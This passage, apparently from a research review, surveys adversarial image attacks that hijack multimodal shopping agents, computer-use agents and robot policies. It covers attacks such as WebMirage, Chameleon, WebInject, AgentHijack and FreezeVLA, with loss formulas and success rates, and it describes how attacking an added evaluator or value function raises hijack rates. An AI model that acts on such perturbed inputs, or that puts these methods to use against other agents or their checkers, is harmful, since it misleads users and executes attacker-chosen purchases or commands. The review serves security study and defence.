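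In the second arrangement, GPT-4o describes every picture on the page before using those descriptions. This protects against the captioner attack, which planted a false belief in only 5% to 6% of tasks when each of the four models wrote its own captions. That figure is also a rough baseline for how often the attacker's goal comes about with an image optimised for a different model. But self-captioning made the CLIP attack more effective. On GPT-4V, the attack planted a false belief in 43% of tasks with self-written captions, compared with 21% with the screenshot alone. Self-captioning is also expensive, because 70% of the pages contain more than ten images.

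A seller cannot know what the next user will ask for. Wu and colleagues reran successful attacks with a different request on the same page. With GPT-4o, 67% of the captioner attacks and 56% of the CLIP attacks worked again.

When Han and colleagues later adapted the method to make agents click the attacker's item, the browser carried out that click only 8.9% to 15.6% of the time.

### Image size and competing text

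A photo loses much of its influence when it is only one part of a screenshot. To find out why, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank background, altered the first, and asked the model which picture matched the attacker's description. They varied the width of the pictures and of the screenshot. In half of the conditions, they supplied the text that would surround the picture on a real page, such as the title "1973 Suzuki TS250".

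| Width of picture / screenshot, in pixels | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

A model picking at random would choose the altered picture a quarter of the time, so the 29% in the first row is weak evidence of an effect. The pattern across the rows is clearer, with larger pictures helping the attacker and accurate text hurting the attacker in every row. The number of pixels available to show the altered object seems to matter as well as the picture's share of the screenshot. A 128-pixel picture takes up four times as large a share of the small screenshot as a 256-pixel picture does of the large one, but it did worse once there was text.

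Wu and colleagues conclude that some settings are easier to attack, such as mobile apps, which have relatively large pictures and little text.

Accurate text offers less protection against an attacker with more access. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) built 200 shopping scenarios, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and altered the photo of the expensive one by at most 8/255. One phone agent, told to respect a price constraint such as buying the cheapest item, chose the expensive item in 82% of scenarios, compared with 4% with clean photos and 7% with random noise. The attacker had the model's weights and knew where the item would appear on the screen, so they could optimise the image directly for the click's coordinates. Images optimised on two open models still worked on GPT-4o in 41% of scenarios, but the attacker again needed the page layout.

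### Why an added checker can help or harm

Developers often add a second model to catch an agent's mistakes. In one design, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt and judges whether the agent did what the user asked. If it didn't, the evaluator writes a short comment and the agent tries again. In another design, called tree search, the main model proposes several actions, a value function scores the result of each, and the agent takes the most promising one.

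Wu and colleagues added each of these to the GPT-4o agent with LLaVA captions, which the captioner attack had hijacked in 31% of tasks:

| Added component | Attack success if the component is clean | Attack success if the attacker also targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

A clean evaluator lowers the attack success rate by rejecting some hijacked attempts. An attacked evaluator might approve those attempts, but that alone would only return the rate to 31%. To push it higher, the evaluator must also turn some failed attacks into successes. It can do this by rejecting an attempt that served the user correctly and writing a comment that steers the agent toward the attacker's goal. With tree search, the main model proposes several actions at each step, so one of them is more likely to suit the attacker, and a corrupted value function can then select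 it.

In the graph, a component that receives only trusted input usually lowers the weight of the arrows after it. But an evaluator has to look at the page to judge what happened there, and the page contains the attacker's image, so adding an evaluator also adds an arrow with weight 1. A developer who tests the evaluator only against images aimed at the main model will measure the improvement to 25% and miss the rise to 36%.

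The differences are modest, at 10 to 14 tasks each out of 200, and the standard error of a single 31% result is about three percentage points. Both components show an effect in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible, but the exact sizes are uncertain. Wu and colleagues also tried safety prompts and consistency checks, with limited gains.

### Biasing a choice among suitable items

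In many purchases, an attacker can profit without making the agent believe anything false. If eight speakers all suit the request, the agent only has to prefer the attacker's. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, tested this with pages of eight films or eight products, counting how often the agent picked the attacker's item in 100 rounds per model and setting. An agent choosing at random would pick it 12.5% of the time.

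The attacker may edit the item's description and change its photo by at most 8/255. Jiang and colleagues call the setting black-box, but the attacker sees users' requests and must be able to query the agent repeatedly. GPT-4.1 rewrites the description in several rounds, and the attacker observes the agent's response after each one.

For the photo, Jiang and colleagues used the same idea as the CLIP attack, with 12 encoders drawn at random from a pool of 19 at each step. To find text that would make a product more attractive, they tried many pairs of wanted and unwanted text on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, and read its selection probabilities directly. "Best" followed by the product category worked well as the wanted text, with "Skip this" as the unwanted text. Qwen2.5-VL was also one of the models under attack, so the results on it are not strictly black-box.

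| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and photo | Shop, text only | Shop, text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

The rewritten description accounted for most of the attack's effect. Altering the photo as well added between zero and eight percentage points, and with 100 rounds the standard error of each figure is up to five points. Altering the photo never weakened the attack in eight comparisons, so it probably has a small effect.

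In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues kept the text unchanged and altered the photo to suggest a feature many buyers search for, such as a marble table. This raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the item from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's rate from 6.5% to 25.3%. The older CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues had little effect, raising GPT-4.1's rate from 7.1% to 8.2% and leaving Qwen2.5-VL's at 4.7%. The rates without an attack differ between the two methods, so the trials were probably not the same.

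The same kind of perturbation changed descriptions far more easily than choices. Jiang and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so that GPT-4.1 would, for example, describe an apple as an orange, and this worked in 62.5% of cases. In the shop, altering the photo alone moved the model's choices by seven percentage points. Success rates for image descriptions therefore overstate what a seller could achieve on a page where the text stays accurate and several products are suitable.

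### Comparing LLaVA and Qwen agents

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small online shop and gave two open models simple orders such as "buy a sweater". Two attacks, projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method, used the weights of the model under attack. The basic iterative method differs only in starting from the clean image instead of a random point nearby. A third attack used four CLIP encoders to push the photo's features away from those of the clean photo, without aiming for any particular text. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and each condition had 630 trials.

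| Correct purchases | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photos | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP attack | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of up to 66.9% for LLaVA and 15.5% for Qwen, counting every trial without a correct purchase as a success. The rates therefore include ordinary errors, since 9.8% of LLaVA's trials and 1.7% of Qwen's failed even with clean photos. They also include purchases that don't benefit the attacker. In one published example, the user wanted pants, the altered photo showed a sweatshirt, and the agent chose a golf bag. An attacker who wants to sell a particular item would succeed less often than these rates suggest.

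Qwen was much more robust in this test, but the comparison favours it because the CLIP attack was built on four encoders, including the one LLaVA-v1.5 uses. Qwen has a different encoder, so the attack had to transfer. The two attacks that used Qwen's own weights should have been at least as strong as the CLIP attack, yet they did less damage. Those two attacks were probably far from the strongest possible, so Qwen's worst case may be considerably lower than 84.5%.

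Other results make it hard to call the Qwen models robust in general. In the photo-only test by Jiang and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5-VL was easier to sway than GPT-4.1. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that steers the product choices of the newer Qwen3-VL and works better for photos the model already tends to choose.

### Results on newer models

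Wu and colleagues attacked models that are now old. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with SSA-CWA, an ensemble attack from 2023, and with a new attack. Both had a budget of 16/255 and aimed to make the model describe a different picture. SSA-CWA succeeded on 11% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 12% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The new attack succeeded on 60%, 61% and 97%, although it also used only four CLIP encoders. Its main improvement is to average the gradients from many crops of the image at each step, which removes much of the noise from the direction of change. A low success rate for an old attack is therefore poor evidence that a new model is robust.

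Those tests concern descriptions, but an altered photo can also change which product a newer model recommends. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and several other models recommended a G-Shock over a cheaper watch. After the attacker altered the cheaper watch's photo to match the features of a Rolex Submariner, all of them recommended the cheaper watch. The test used only one pair of watches, so it doesn't establish a success rate for product recommendations in general.

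## From a changed model output to an executed browser action

An attack that reliably makes the model recommend the attacker's watch can still fail at two later steps. The agent's software has to turn the model's answer into a command, and that command has to act on the attacker's item on the page as displayed when the command runs.

### Why "click 3" can hit the wrong product

Suppose a shop shows four red blankets, which the agent's software numbers 1 to 4. The attacker's blanket is third, so the attacker optimises the blanket's photo until the model outputs "click 3". When a user's agent opens the page, the model outputs "click 3" and the browser opens the attacker's listing. If the shop later changes its ranking so that the attacker's blanket is second and a rival's is third, the model again outputs "click 3", but the browser opens the rival's listing.

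The model gave the attacker's intended answer both times, but only one answer led to the intended click. Comparing the model's text with the target would give two successes, while checking the browser would give one. If the blanket were equally likely to appear in any of the four places, the success rate could be 100% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

Labels can also change while the products stay in the same order. If the software numbers every clickable element from the top of the page, a cookie notice with one button at the top changes element 21 to element 22. Agents that click on coordinates have a similar problem, because an item's coordinates change when it moves down a row.

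Reloading the page can also change which competing products appear. A photo that made the model prefer one blanket over three dull ones may fail when a closer match to the request appears beside it.

Even on an unchanged page, the agent's software acts only on the command in the model's answer. In an example from Han and colleagues, the model writes several sentences about a carpet, and the software keeps only a few fields, such as the letter after "ELEMENT" and the command after "ACTION".

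Some agents, such as SeeAct from *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), add a second query to the model. The model first describes the next action in words. The software then lists the page's elements as multiple-choice options, along with "none", and the model picks one. An altered image may change the description without changing the choice.

### What earlier attacks counted as success

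Three papers from 2025 tried to make the model produce a fixed output and mostly judged success by the model's text. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) introduced Chameleon, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who uploads one image to a busy website. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues), now better known as WebInject, gave the attacker control of the whole page. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues) used malicious image patches against operating-system agents, which control a whole computer, not just a browser.

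| Attack | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | One uploaded image, in an unpredictable position | The answer exactly matches a command to open a chosen web address | 16.6% to 50.1%, depending on the model |
| WebInject | The page's source code, and so every pixel of the page | The model outputs the exact target action, usually a click at set coordinates | 96.3% to 97.5%, depending on the model |
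| Malicious image patches | About one-seventh of the screen | The output exactly matches a harmful program | 75% to 100% on new requests and screens |

Chameleon's rates are the lowest, but its attacker also has the least control. To prepare the image for changing pages, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn six real websites into empty templates. A program then filled the templates with items from the same sites, more than 5,000 per site on average, and optimised the image across the resulting pages by minimising

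$$L = L_{\text{command}} + 0.3\,\frac{A_{\text{out}}}{A_{\text{in}}}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the target command. In the second, $A_{\text{in}}$ is the model's average attention to the attacker's image and $A_{\text{out}}$ is its average attention to the rest of the screenshot. On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a model specialised for operating screens, the attack succeeded 32.6% of the time. Without the attention term the rate was 28.0%, and with 100 hand-collected screenshots in place of the generated pages it was 16.7%. Optimising the image without any surrounding page, as Wu and colleagues had done, gave 5.3%.

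Chameleon's command uses a web address, which means the same thing wherever the image appears, so it avoids the "click 3" problem. The scoring is also strict, since one extra space counts as a failure. But the success rates come from simulated screenshots, and Zhang and colleagues ran the complete loop in a browser for only one example, so the paper doesn't show how often the attack works in a browser. In that example, on a copy of a music site, the agent opened the first playlist as instructed when the image was clean, but opened a promotional site when the image was altered.

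WebInject's attacker owns the page or has broken into it, and can compute a separate perturbation for each page, request and click. The attacker therefore mostly knows the layout in advance, but a screenshot also depends on the monitor's colour profile. When Wang and colleagues computed a perturbation on the screenshot and simply added it to the page's pixels, the attack never worked. They had to train a neural network to imitate the colour conversion so that the optimisation could account for it. They acknowledge that the attack may not apply to highly trusted sites such as Amazon, where an outsider probably can't edit the source code.

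A high success rate on the model's first answer doesn't guarantee that the model will then pick the element the attacker wants. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt WebInject and tested it on SeeAct, separately scoring the model's first answer, a description, and its multiple-choice pick of an element. With Phi-4, the description matched the attacker's goal in 81.6% of cases, but both the description and the pick matched in only 17.2%. With LLaVA-1.6, the rate dropped only slightly, from 79.1% to 75.4%. The paper's own attack, which alters only a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, barely dropped on Phi-4 (from 98.3% to 97.2%) but fell from 95.0% to 70.2% on Llama 3.2.

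The scoring may explain part of these drops, because a similar sentence was enough at the first stage, while the second required the exact action and element. Dai and colleagues also had to reimplement WebInject without the original code. They worked from stored screenshots, so no browser executed any of the chosen actions.

The step from text to execution is shorter for malicious image patches. The agent's software runs Python code that the model writes, so little prevents a harmful program from running once the model has written it. Aichberger and colleagues used one program of 33 tokens that fills the computer's memory and another of 52 tokens that opens a pornographic website. They placed the patch in a desktop wallpaper or in a social media post.

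A patch optimised for one request on one screenshot always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, it worked in 31% to 100% of cases, depending on the harmful program, the setting and how randomly the model chose its words. It never worked on a different screenshot. Patches optimised across 12 requests and 12 screens worked on new screens, but they sat in a fixed position, either the middle of the wallpaper or the first post in the feed. Success fell when the agent had to find the social media site itself, which took up to ten steps. In those runs, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, the memory program appeared in 67% of cases on new screens and the website program in 42%.

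### How WebMirage prepares an image for a changing page

Han and colleagues designed the WebMirage attack to make an agent click the attacker's item rather than give a fixed answer. They first found the places on a site where the attacker's image could appear. They called these places "role slots", meaning positions with the same function and nearly the same size, such as the cells of a product grid. They assigned the functions by hand, once for each website.

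At every optimisation step, a program recomposes the page. It puts the attacker's image in a random slot, fills the other slots with competing images and rebuilds the list of elements as the agent's software would. The target answer changes along with the page. In the blanket example it is "click 3" when the attacker's blanket is third and "click 2" when it is second. As a formula, the program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives

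$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\big[L\big(I_{k,z}(\delta),\ q_k,\ y_k\big)\big]$$

where $k$ is the slot, $z$ the competing images and $I$ the resulting screenshot. The text input $q_k$ contains the request and the current element list, $y_k$ is the answer with the correct label for that page, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over recomposed pages. An image that always produced the number 3 would score badly here. The image has to make the model choose the item, whatever its label is at the time.

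The second change concerns the loss $L$. If the target is a complete answer, the optimisation spends much of its effort on reproducing an explanation that the agent's software discards. Han and colleagues used CodeQL, a tool for analysing source code, to trace which parts of the answer reach the browser command. They then computed the loss on those tokens only:

$$L_{\text{action}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log P\big(y^{a_i}\mid y^{<a_i},\ I,\ q\big)$$

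Here $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the positions of the tokens that matter, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives each of those tokens after the preceding text. The average target shrank from 88 tokens to 9.5, and the average success rate rose from 70.4% to 91.9%. The optimisation finished after 441 epochs on average, whereas with complete answers it had not converged after 1,500.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* deals with moving items in another way. Its attack raises the share of the model's visual attention that goes to the attacker's photo, averaged over all positions in the product grid, and has no target command. In a mock shop with five products, agents chose the attacker's item in 83.7% of cases on average when its photo was perturbed within a budget of only 8/255, compared with about 20% when the photo was clean.

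### WebMirage's results in the browser

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. On those sites, SeeAct and another agent, WebVoyager, each ran on five open models. The other 540 tasks were in VisualWebArena's shop, with a sixth model and two ways of listing the elements. An attack counted as successful if the browser carried out the intended action on the attacker's item. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

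| Agent | WebMirage | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0% | 16.7% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 17.9% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 96.2% | 18.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Set-of-Marks | 95.8% | 16.6% |
| Average | 91.9% | 17.4% |

Chameleon was the strongest of the three earlier attacks in the comparison, which also included the method from VisualWebArena-Adv. WebMirage rarely disturbed unrelated tasks. Agents selected the attacker's item in 1.8% to 3.0% of cases when it was visible but irrelevant to the request.

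The comparison puts Chameleon at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues replaced its web address with a fixed click on one label, which exposed it to the problem its original command avoids. They also halved its perturbation budget from 32/255 to 16/255. But Chameleon had similar trouble in the mock shop, where agents on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL chose its item in 24% to 41% of cases. The shorter target explains only part of WebMirage's lead, because it still reached 70.4% with complete answers. Much of the rest probably comes from updating the label on every recomposed page.

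The 91.9% average comes from page arrangements that the program had used during optimisation. For SeeAct, Han and colleagues also tested new arrangements, in which the item had moved or its competitors had changed. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Type of website | WebMirage, seen | WebMirage, unseen | Chameleon, seen | Chameleon, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
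| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

WebMirage's success rate drops little on new arrangements, so the attack does not depend on one particular page. A harder test used 420 retail tasks with exactly four suitable items. When both the position and the competing items changed, success fell to 80.0% at the largest number of position shifts. Rewording the request had a smaller effect, lowering average success from 94.1% to 89.8% across 30 rewrites per task.

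Home services were the hardest category for WebMirage, partly because the site shows small profile photos and partly because requests often depend on something a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter's experience. In a controlled test, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases when the altered image filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. On retail tasks, halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 cut success from 93.8% to 73.2%.

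Han and colleagues also let SeeAct continue to the end of each task. In 86.9% of runs, the agent selected the attacker's item and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider, only 3.1 percentage points below the rate for selection alone. Among the runs that failed after the selection, 90.6% ended at a login page, a pop-up or a loading error. In the other 9.4%, the agent drifted away from the attacker's item. One would expect this pattern, since buying the wrong blanket takes the same steps as buying the right one.

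These rates depend on favourable conditions. The attacker had the model's weights and the agent's code, and all six models were open. Images optimised on one model rarely worked on unrelated model families. Han and colleagues included a task only if the agent, when not under attack, completed it and chose an item other than the attacker's. Every successful attack therefore changed the agent's choice, but the results leave out tasks at which the agent is unreliable. They tested only agents that pick from labelled elements, not those that click on coordinates.

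On the public sites, a controlled browser swapped in the altered image locally, so no real customer saw it. The swap also bypassed any resizing or compression a site applies to uploaded photos.

### From the model's text to a changed computer

WebMirage's tests don't show how many attacks fail at each stage. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a more ambitious attack, in which an image on a web page is meant to make a computer-use agent open a terminal and run a harmful command. The commands included copying the user's private login key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service.

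Liu and colleagues combined 15 such goals with two web pages and four harmless user requests, such as writing a short work log. This gave 120 cases for each of five models, or 600 in total. The altered image measured 700 by 500 pixels, had a perturbation budget of about 32/255 and stayed in the same place throughout. They optimised the image separately for each model, with access to the model's weights.

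They define three measures, each as a share of all cases:

- T-ASR counts a case if the model's output contains the complete target text.
- TAPR counts it if the parser's output fits the target action, such as opening a terminal and issuing the command in the syntax that the agent expects.
- E2E-ASR counts it if a check of the virtual machine afterwards finds the intended change, for example a copy of the key in the attacker's folder.

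| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Judged by text output alone, UI-TARS would appear the most vulnerable to the attack, but the attack never changed anything on the computer it controlled. In the live runs, UI-TARS often misclicked or repeated actions. Aguvis tended to produce malformed commands, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting. Even when the parser accepted a command, the agent sometimes typed it into the wrong window.

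The first drop, from 84.5% to 47.0%, is harder to interpret than the second. Liu and colleagues define T-ASR over the live cases in their scoring rules but describe it elsewhere as an offline measure. In some failed cases, the model produced the target text in offline tests but a different answer in the live run. The drop may therefore include failures caused by displaying the image in a real browser as well as commands that the parser rejected.

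The attack also depended on exact placement. In a separate test, the image produced the target text in 11 of 12 cases at its original position and in none of 96 at eight positions around it. An attacker who can't control the page layout would probably have a success rate well below 20.3%. A successful attack can be hard to notice, though. In one run, the agent copied a file to the attacker's folder and then returned to the user's installation task.

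AgentHijack's 20.3% and WebMirage's 91.9% do not show which attack is more effective. A shopping agent is already about to click on a product, so WebMirage only has to change which one. AgentHijack has to produce a complete command unrelated to the user's request, and the command must then take effect on the computer. Han and colleagues also removed every task that the agent failed without an attack, whereas Liu and colleagues counted all 120 cases for each model, including models that struggled to operate the computer. The models, image sizes and perturbation budgets also differ. WebMirage's 86.9% for completed tasks is no more comparable to AgentHijack's 20.3%, because the user had asked for the steps that follow the wrong selection.

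## Steering robots by altering camera frames digitally

A robot policy turns almost any output into a movement, whereas a web agent's software may reject a malformed command. In the attacks below, software between the camera and the policy adds a small perturbation to each frame. The attacker usually can't change the user's instruction, the model's weights or the readings from the robot's joints. The experiments assume this access to the camera stream, so they don't show whether an attacker could get it on a deployed robot.

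### Choosing the wrong action

An attacker can push the robot's action away from the correct one or pull it toward a chosen one. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, write the two losses as

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\lVert A(x+\delta) - a \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = \lVert A(x+\delta) - a_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

where $A(x+\delta)$ is the action that the policy computes from the altered frame. The correct action $a$ is usually the policy's own action on the clean frame, and $a_{\text{target}}$ could be a constant movement to the left. The optimisation minimises whichever loss the attacker has chosen.

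OpenVLA's choice among its 256 action tokens has no useful gradient, so the attacker works with the token probabilities instead. To cause a chosen movement, the attacker can minimize $-\log P$ of the target token. An untargeted attack that only makes the correct token less likely may fail, because the model may pick the neighboring token, which encodes nearly the same movement.

On a scale from −1 to 1, each bin is 2/256 wide, or about 0.008. A shift of 20 bins changes the movement by

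$$20 \times \tfrac{2}{256} \approx 0.16$$

which is 8% of the full range. If the scale stands for −2 to +2 centimetres per step, the gripper ends up about 3.1 millimetres off after one step.

### A fresh perturbation for each frame or one fixed pattern

The attacker can compute a new perturbation for every frame or prepare one pattern and add it to all of them. A new perturbation fits the current frame exactly, but the attacker needs the live image, the model's gradients and a fast graphics card while the robot is moving. To prepare a fixed pattern, the attacker needs the model and a set of typical frames beforehand. During the attack, the software only adds that pattern to each frame.

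Chen and colleagues compared the two on diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until a sequence of movements remains. They allowed changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, about 8/255, and aimed for the maximum value in every action dimension. These are the task failure rates in four simulated tasks, with 50 runs each:

| Task | Clean frames | Random noise | Fixed pattern | Fresh perturbation |
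|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 0% | 0% | 6% | 98% |
| Move a can | 8% | 12% | 92% | 100% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 8% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Hang up a tool | 14% | 18% | 100% | 100% |

The fresh perturbation was much more damaging than the fixed pattern only on the easiest task. On the others, the fixed pattern was nearly as damaging and required no computation during the run. When Chen and colleagues instead pushed the action away from the correct one, fresh perturbations made the robot fail to lift the block in only 38% of runs. This may be because a constant target pushes the arm the same way every time, whereas an untargeted push may change direction between frames.

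Each new perturbation took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card, even though the attack used only the error of a single denoising step. Computing gradients through the whole denoising chain took about 70 seconds. OpenVLA makes six decisions a second, which leaves about 0.17 seconds for each frame. A simulator can pause while the attacker computes, but a real robot would act on an old frame or visibly stall.

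*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that speed by attacking only OpenVLA's vision encoder and projector. One optimisation step takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Its strongest setting at 4/255 uses six steps, or 0.36 seconds per frame, which is still about twice the time available.

### How small errors add up

If an attack added the 3.1 millimetres from the bin example to every step, always in the same direction, the gripper would be 3.8 centimetres off after 12 steps, or two seconds. That could be enough to miss a bowl. If the direction varied at random, most of the errors would cancel and the typical offset would be about 1.1 centimetres.

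Visual feedback can limit the offset. If the policy sees it and removes a share $g$ of it at each step, while the attack adds an error $d$, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-g)\,e_t + d$$

and the offset $e$ stops growing at $d/g$. That is about 6 millimetres if the policy removes half of the offset each time and 31 millimetres if it removes a tenth. But the policy has to see the offset in the same frames that the attacker alters, so it may correct too little or in the wrong direction. Nor does feedback help once the gripper has knocked the bowl off the table.

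Many newer policies also process camera frames less often. Li and colleagues note that a policy that predicts several actions from one image replans less frequently. In the tests in *DRIFT* (2026), the models π0 and π0.5 carry out five actions before they process another frame. In the example, five errors would build up between corrections. Even if the policy removed half of the offset each time it processed a frame, the limit would rise from 6 to 31 millimetres.

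An attacker can also use feedback by watching the robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) prepared four fixed patterns, one for each direction of movement. They optimised each pattern to maximise the average predicted movement in its direction over many frames. The patterns covered a quarter of the image and changed pixel values by up to 64/255, far more than in the other attacks. At run time, a human operator switched between them with a keyboard.

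In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, holding one pattern for 150 steps made the robot drift further and further off the intended line. When an operator switched patterns to correct it, the drift stayed small. Operators reached targets they chose in all 40 trials on each of four tasks. Three tasks were simulated, and the fourth used a real wheeled robot, with the patterns inserted digitally into its camera stream.

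Yin and colleagues also tried to use a fixed pattern to reproduce a complete target behaviour, but this failed in all 160 trials. They got the target actions by moving the goal in the scene and recording what the policy did. In the block-pushing task, the policy had learned only one goal position and made nearly the same movements wherever the goal was, so the recorded actions were not useful targets.

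These policies were small models without language instructions, so the 100% rate doesn't carry over to VLA models.

### Making OpenVLA fail its tasks

Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA while it carried out LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs in each of the four suites. The attack alters each new frame to make the projector's output less similar to its output for the clean frame, again measured by cosine similarity. It doesn't aim for any particular movement.

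One version alters only about a tenth of the image. It takes an attention map from one of OpenVLA's two encoders and restricts the changes to the squares with the highest values, which lie mostly on the robot's arm. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks on average. With altered frames, the average failure rates were:

| Budget and optimisation steps | Random noise | Whole frame altered | About 10% of squares altered |
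|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 2 steps | 24.3% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| 4/255, 4 steps | 25.2% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 4/255, 6 steps | 25.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255, 8 steps | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

Random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the optimisation. Altering a few important squares worked as well as altering the whole frame. The low failure rate at 2/255 may understate the risk, because that attack also had only two steps. At 4/255, adding two steps raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%.

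Zhang and colleagues compare their attack's 0.06 seconds per step with the 15 hours that an earlier method needs to make one adversarial patch. But an attacker makes the patch only once, whereas the new attack runs on every frame. At 0.36 seconds per frame, the new attack takes 15 hours of computation for 150,000 frames, which OpenVLA processes in about seven hours at full speed.

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a set of tests whose visual attacks also targeted OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks. These attacks are not limited to small pixel changes. One uses the whole model's gradients to optimise a patch that maximises the squared distance between the correct action and the predicted one. The average failure rate was 75.4% with a patch that looked like a small object in the scene and 100% with a patch on the robot's arm.

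Yan and colleagues also tested several kinds of unoptimised random noise. Average failure rates ranged from 48.5% with Gaussian noise to 84.9% with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose noise changed each value by at most 8/255. Yan and colleagues' Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 30, presumably in brightness steps, so it was much stronger.

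It is hard to tell how much of this damage the attacks caused, because the results include neither clean runs nor runs with an unoptimised patch in the same position. A patch on the arm may cause failures just by hiding the gripper. Runs ended after 200 steps, which may have cut off long tasks that the robot would have completed. Yan and colleagues describe five trials per task, but ten tasks with five trials each cannot produce a rate such as 21.43%. The failure rate for speckle noise is 53.8% in the table but 83.3% in the text. VLA-Fool therefore supports the claim that OpenVLA is sensitive to strong visual disturbance, but its exact rates are weak evidence.

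### Predictions on recorded frames

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) tests OpenVLA's predicted actions on stored frames, with 200 LIBERO frames per setting and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. This takes few resources and isolates the model's response, but it can't replace testing on a running task, because a robot may recover from a large error in one frame or fail because a small error repeats.

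In simulated indoor navigation, Yin and colleagues' patterns shifted the predicted movement in the intended direction on only 66% to 70% of stored frames. The operators still reached their targets in every trial because they could correct a wrong movement in the next step.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested single images, aiming to make the robot do nothing. It trained each perturbation to make the model output a token that stands for inaction. For OpenVLA this was a special "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA and π0 it was the token that ends an action sequence. The loss is $-\log P(\text{freeze} \mid x+\delta,\ c)$, where $c$ is the instruction.

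The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask, so Wang and colleagues optimised each image against 20 instructions at once. The program alternated between replacing words in those instructions with synonyms that made the robot less likely to freeze and updating the image to make it freeze anyway. The wording could become very odd, and in one case "scale" became "see cable car".

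The perturbation budget was 4/255, with 100 optimisation steps. An attack counted as successful if the altered image made the model freeze when it received the original instruction for the task. The success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, were:

| Model | Random noise | One instruction | 20 instructions | 20 instructions with synonym search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
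| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using many instructions. The synonym search added only two or three percentage points on SpatialVLA and OpenVLA, though it helped more on π0. Wang and colleagues list π0 as producing continuous movements, so it is unclear how an end token would stop it.

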